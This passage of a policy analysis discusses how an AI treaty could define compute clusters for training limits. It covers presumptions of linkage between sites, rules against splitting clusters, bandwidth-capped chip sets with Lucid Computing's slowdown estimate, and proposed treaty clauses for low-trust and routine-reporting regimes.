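| Place and network | North 80,000; South 60,000; rental hall 120,000 | Rental hall, all year | Rental hall, 51 weeks | March run |
| Place, network and job | 80,000, but 110,000 in June | Rental hall, one week | None | March run |
| Network and job | 80,000, but 140,000 in March and 110,000 in June | North and South, three weeks; rental hall, one week | None | None |
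| Place or job | As in the first row, but North and South 140,000 in March | Rental hall, all year; North and South, three weeks | Rental hall, 51 weeks | None |
| Place, network or job | North and South 140,000; rental hall 120,000 | All three sites, all year | North and South, 49 weeks; rental hall, 51 weeks | None |
| Presumption, nothing proved | North and South 140,000; rental hall 120,000 | All three sites, all year | North and South, 49 weeks; rental hall, 51 weeks | None |
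| Presumption, separation proved | North 80,000; South 60,000; rental hall 60,000 twice | None | None | None, if joint jobs still count |

The executive order's combination, in the first row, is the only one that makes both kinds of error.

The "network and job" rule makes no mistakes in this example, but the fleet has no training run over slow links, like Google's experiment with a 12-billion-parameter model. The rule would miss such a run. It also depends on evidence about jobs, but the tools for gathering that evidence aren't ready, and inspectors can't find a breach until the run has begun.

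Whether the errors under "or" count as errors depends on the treaty's purpose. A government that worries about a sudden large training run may want to prohibit the rental hall as it stands, because its owner can assemble a 110,000-chip job within days. If a government only wants to stop such runs, the owner is falsely accused for 51 weeks, but the presumption lets the owner end the accusations by rebuilding the network.

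### Linked until shown to be separate

A presumption sets the default when nobody can be sure whether sites count as one cluster or several. US energy regulators presume that power plants a few miles apart are separate, while export officials presume that connected chip-factory buildings are one facility. The second approach suits an AI treaty better, because it is much easier to prove that two sites are linked than to prove that they aren't.

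Scher and colleagues use similar presumptions elsewhere in their draft. Broken or surplus chips count as working chips until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction. Sales of AI chips between members have a presumption of approval, and sales to non-members have a presumption of denial. If the technical body can't verify what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch the chips off. But their definition of a cluster has no presumption, so an inspector who relied on its network condition would have to prove that a fast link exists.

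The burden of proof should fall on the state where the chips are, because states are the parties to the treaty. That state can then use national law to require the operator to supply the cabling plan and admit inspectors. If North and South were in different countries, either state could prove on its own that they were separated by having the optical equipment removed from its end of the fibre.

The treaty also has to say how much proof is enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The numbers came from how much doubt each government was politically willing to accept, not from seismologists. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspections. Daley warns that in an AI agreement,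 domestic opponents could use any remaining doubt to demand more access, which would expose more secrets.

Drafters can limit such demands by listing the required evidence in advance. To separate two groups of chips, a state could have to show that:

- the groups share no switch, storage system or management network, or that every connection between them passes through a speed limiter that inspectors have sealed;
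- inspectors can watch the space between the groups, such as an empty aisle, so that they would notice a new cable;
- restoring a fast link would take more than 30 days, or inspectors would learn of it within a day.

The last item offers two options because a technician can remove a speed limiter in minutes. A day's warning is useful at the rental hall, whose 120,000 chips need about 24 days to perform 10^26 operations. It is much less useful at a hall with a million chips, which needs less than three days. For a hall of that size, drafters should accept only a separation that takes a long time to reverse.

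Software partitions, disabled ports and promises not to use a cable would not be enough. Nor would selling half the chips to a subsidiary.

Someone also has to judge the evidence. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China can each veto decisions of the technical body. If the same veto applied here, either country could keep its rival's halls in breach by refusing to accept any proof. Requiring decisions by a deadline, with reasons, would make this harder, and the treaty could send disputed cases to an independent panel.

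In the example fleet, the owner of North and South would have to give up the fibre, and the owner of the rental hall would have to split its fabric in two. North and South would still have ordinary internet connections, which may be fast enough for low-communication training. Proof of separate equipment should therefore only cancel the presumption, and chips in the two groups should count together again if they later work on one job.

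### When an owner splits a cluster

The presumption applies to chips that share a campus or a private link, so an owner could try to avoid it by spreading chips over sites that share neither. Kryś and colleagues list this compute structuring among the risks of distributed training. A treaty could lower the limit until it covers each smaller group of chips, but *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that lower limits make chips harder to track and the tracking more intrusive. A more precise response is to keep counting the chips together even when they are split up.

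Scher and colleagues would forbid states to break up or reassign a set of chips to escape coverage. They would also forbid rotating small, unmonitored sets among sites to defeat monitoring. Both rules depend on the owner's purpose, which is hard to prove. If the owner of the rental hall moves 30,000 chips to another city, it can say that electricity is cheaper there, which may be true.

Inspectors could more easily apply a rule about what happened to the chips. Chips that leave a cluster but stay under common control would still count as part of it until the state proves that the two groups are separate. After the move, the rental hall would have 90,000 chips, but the count would stay at 120,000 until inspectors had checked both sites. The owner could still split the hall but would have to show that the split was real, a requirement that would not apply to the owner of two sites with no shared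 history.

The rule should also cover chips that one buyer ordered together, since a company can split a cluster before building it by having 120,000 chips delivered to six addresses.

The treaty needs to define "common control." American air-pollution officials treat common control as the power to dictate another party's decisions. For AI chips, the relevant decisions are what the chips compute and how they are connected, so either the tenant or the operator could have control. An owner that sold 30,000 chips but kept the right to run its own jobs on them would still control them.

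The rule must apply only to clusters that somebody has split. If it added up all the chips under common control, a company with 30 unconnected data centres of 20,000 chips each would have a "cluster" of 600,000 chips, and the treaty would limit the size of companies.

Inspectors could detect a split by comparing records. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, states update their register of covered chips at least every 90 days, with serial numbers where available, and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Two successive registers would show which chips had left the rental hall and where they had gone. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, also recommends forensic accounting, which could help trace several small buyers to the same owner.

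### Small groups with capped links

Splitting the rental hall in half gives inspectors one aisle to watch. An owner might want to divide a hall into hundreds of small clusters so it could keep adding chips without exceeding the limit. Inspectors would then need a simple way to check every division.

In a 2024 paper for RAND, an American research institute, Kulp and colleagues proposed the "fixed set", which MIRI describes as a small set of chips that are tightly networked with one another but can't easily be networked with other chips. If the owner of the rental hall grouped its hosts in eights, the hall would have 1,875 sets of 64 chips. Each set would keep its fast internal network and have one slow link to the outside. Inspectors would check those 1,875 links and make sure that no set had any other outside connection, instead of tracing about 360,000 links.

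A company could still serve users from such sets, because serving a model needs far less outside traffic than training one. MIRI compares the two for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. In training, with a step every ten seconds, each copy of the model would send and receive a total of about 270 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 chips serving the model to users needs about 1.4 megabytes a second, nearly 200,000 times less.

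A small experiment supports the idea. Diana Sarbakysh and Art Moskvin, working under MIRI's supervision, connected two hosts with two Nvidia A100 chips each and measured the traffic between them:

| Work | Traffic between the hosts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 gigabytes a second |
| DiLoCo training, exchange every 500 steps | Bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second |
| Generating images | Up to about 700 kilobytes a second |
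| Answering in text | About 10 kilobytes a second |

One analysis concluded that a cap of one megabyte a second would let the hosts serve users but stop the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. DiLoCo reduced total traffic about a hundredfold, but its bursts of traffic still stood out.

The experiment used only four chips, far fewer than a production cluster has, and trained models of at most 8 billion parameters. The monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could easily have faked the readings. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the cap, so a real system would need an exception for loading. The experiment didn't cover reinforcement learning, which may need much less communication than ordinary training.

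The 30-day rule would count a permanently capped link at its hardware's full speed, because the operator could remove the cap. The treaty should keep that rule for caps that the operator sets in software. If the cap comes from a sealed limiter that the operator can't change alone, the treaty should count the link at the capped speed for as long as the seal is intact. Lucid Computing suggests that two rival parties could each build a limiter and install both in series on the link. The slower limiter would set the speed, so neither party would have to trust the other's device.

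Scher and colleagues would let their treaty's technical body restrict the bandwidth between chips for this purpose. The example treaty allows training on up to 100,000 chips, so it wouldn't need to cap every link. The owner of the rental hall could leave 100,000 chips on an ordinary network and put the other 20,000 in sets with capped links that only serve users.

### How much a cap might slow training

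Lucid Computing has estimated the effect of one such cap, which would treat each rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips as one set and limit its outside traffic to 1 gigabit a second in each direction, averaged over a minute. The company calculates that training a model with 60 trillion parameters would take at least 350 times as long as on the same chips without the cap. That model is ten times as large as the one the racks are meant to serve.

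This is a company's estimate for its own design, which nobody has yet built or attacked in a test. An AI research tool produced the underlying analysis. The main formula is

**slowdown = normal speed × crossings × data per crossing ÷ (useful share × link speed)**

Normal speed is how many tokens one rack would process in a second without the cap, which Lucid puts at 12,000. Training the model takes about 480 terabytes of memory. A rack has 30.5 terabytes, so the model has to be divided among 16 racks. Each token's results then cross the 15 boundaries between racks once in each direction, or 30 times in all, with about 8,200 bytes per crossing after compression. The useful share is the proportion of racks that hold the part of the model that needs the data, here one in 16. The link carries 125 million bytes a second. This gives

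12,000 × 30 × 8,200 ÷ (1/16 × 125,000,000) ≈ 380,

which Lucid rounds down to 350.

The useful share matters because every request has to pass through a router that sends it to a rack at random, so an operator can't choose which rack receives a piece of data. The estimate depends on this randomness. If the operator could decide which racks share a router, the slowdown might be as little as 25 times, so Lucid wants auditors to assign the racks at random and reshuffle them regularly.

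Lucid also makes several assumptions that favour the operator. It assumes that the chips never fail, that they compute while data is in transit and that fourfold compression doesn't harm the model, which nobody has shown at such a scale. Its central estimates of the slowdown are much higher, at 1,500 times or more. But raising the cap to 10 gigabits a second would reduce every figure by a factor of ten. The slowdown would also be smaller for a model only twice as large as the one the racks serve. The estimates don't apply to training, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that can be done within one rack.

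Taken at face value, a slowdown of 370 times would make an illegal run require far more chips and time. Lucid's example is a run of 10^27 operations, which would normally take about 32,000 chips three months. Under the cap, the same run would take 720,000 chips about four years.

The design would also restrict legitimate users. Each rack could only receive requests and return answers, so any web search or program that a model calls would have to run elsewhere. Engineers couldn't debug interactively on the rack, read company data directly or fine-tune a model there. Because each message in a conversation could go to a different rack, users' software would have to resend the whole conversation each time. Lucid expects ordinary text services to adapt fairly easily, and it says the cap is at least twice the heaviest traffic it modelled. It acknowledges that random routing may slow a busy service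 and that the effect needs more research. Researchers would be affected most, since much of their work requires the access that the design removes.

To make distributed training on unregistered hardware harder, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes that the definition also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

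### A clause for low trust

States that expect one another to cheat need a wide definition and a clear rule for doubtful cases. The following clause would fit the example treaty:

> 1. AI chips count as one cluster if they are on one campus, or if a private link faster than the speed in Annex A joins them or could join them within 30 days.
> 2. A Party may prove that a group of chips on its territory is separate from another group, using the evidence listed in Annex B. The Inspectorate decides within 60 days and gives reasons. The groups count together until it confirms the separation.
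> 3. Chips that leave a cluster but stay under common control, and chips that one buyer ordered together, count as one cluster until a Party proves their separation under paragraph 2.
> 4. Chips that work on one job count as one cluster wherever they are, even if the Inspectorate has confirmed their separation. The number counted is the average number of chips working on the job over any 24 hours in a row.
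> 5. Paragraphs 1, 3 and 4 apply separately, and the largest total counts towards the limit.

The wording has the following reasons:

- "On one campus, or": either fact is enough, and inspectors can establish both before any training begins. "Campus" is harder to get round than "building".
- "Private link": this means capacity that the operator owns or leases, so the public internet doesn't count.
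- "Could join them within 30 days": an operator can't break up a cluster by switching off a link.
- "Annex A": the right speed will change as training methods improve, and an annex is easier to amend than a treaty. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change the size of a covered cluster immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the leading states approve it. The same procedure would work for link speeds.
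- "A Party may prove": the state has the burden of proof, but it can choose to leave two groups linked if their total is legal and it would rather not show anyone the cables.
- "Evidence listed in Annex B": rivals can't keep inventing new demands.
- "Count together until it confirms": any delay is at the expense of the state that has the chips. The 60-day deadline limits how long an unfriendly inspectorate can exploit this.
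- "Stay under common control": inspectors don't have to prove why the owner moved the chips.
- "Even if the Inspectorate has confirmed their separation": separate equipment makes a joint job harder but not impossible.
- "Average over any 24 hours in a row": a ten-minute test of the whole hall isn't a breach.
- "The largest total": unrelated tenants don't become one cluster through a chain of different tests.

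All three sites in the example fleet would breach this clause on the day it took effect, so existing data centres would need time to adapt. Scher and colleagues allow states 120 days to find their covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities. That might be long enough to remove the fibre equipment between North and South and to divide the rental hall.

### A clause for routine reporting

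States that trust each other more, or aren't ready for a limit, could begin by exchanging information. A mistake then costs an operator some paperwork, so the definition can be narrower and much simpler:

> 1. Each Party requires the operator of any cluster of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to report it every quarter, and forwards the reports to the Inspectorate.
> 2. In this clause, a cluster is all the AI chips on one campus and on one data-centre network.
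> 3. The report gives the cluster's location and total processing performance, the speed of every private link to another campus, and any changes planned for the next six months.
> 4. An operator whose cluster no longer exceeds 10,000 H100-equivalents reports for seven more quarters.

The duty falls on the operator, which knows its own hosts and cables. The threshold of 10,000 is a tenth of the example treaty's limit. If ten or fewer linked campuses together exceed 100,000, at least one of them must have more than 10,000, and its operator will have to report its links to the others. The threshold is also about the smallest size that satellites reliably find, so other states could check whether anyone had left out a site.

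Paragraph 2 uses "and", as the executive order did, so that operators can apply it from their own site and cabling plans without asking for a ruling. On its own, it would leave the connection between North and South unreported. Paragraph 3 therefore requires both campuses to report the fibre, so that the Inspectorate can add up the 140,000 chips itself. "Total processing performance" avoids arguments over number formats.

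The quarterly schedule and the six-month outlook come from the reporting rule that BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2024). According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, BIS would have followed a notification with questions. A treaty body could likewise ask questions when a report lists a new link between two large campuses.

The seven extra quarters are based on the same proposal, which would have released a company that no longer met the requirements only after seven quarterly reports without changes. An operator that briefly dropped to 9,900 chips would therefore stay in the system for almost two more years, and the Inspectorate would notice if the cluster grew again.
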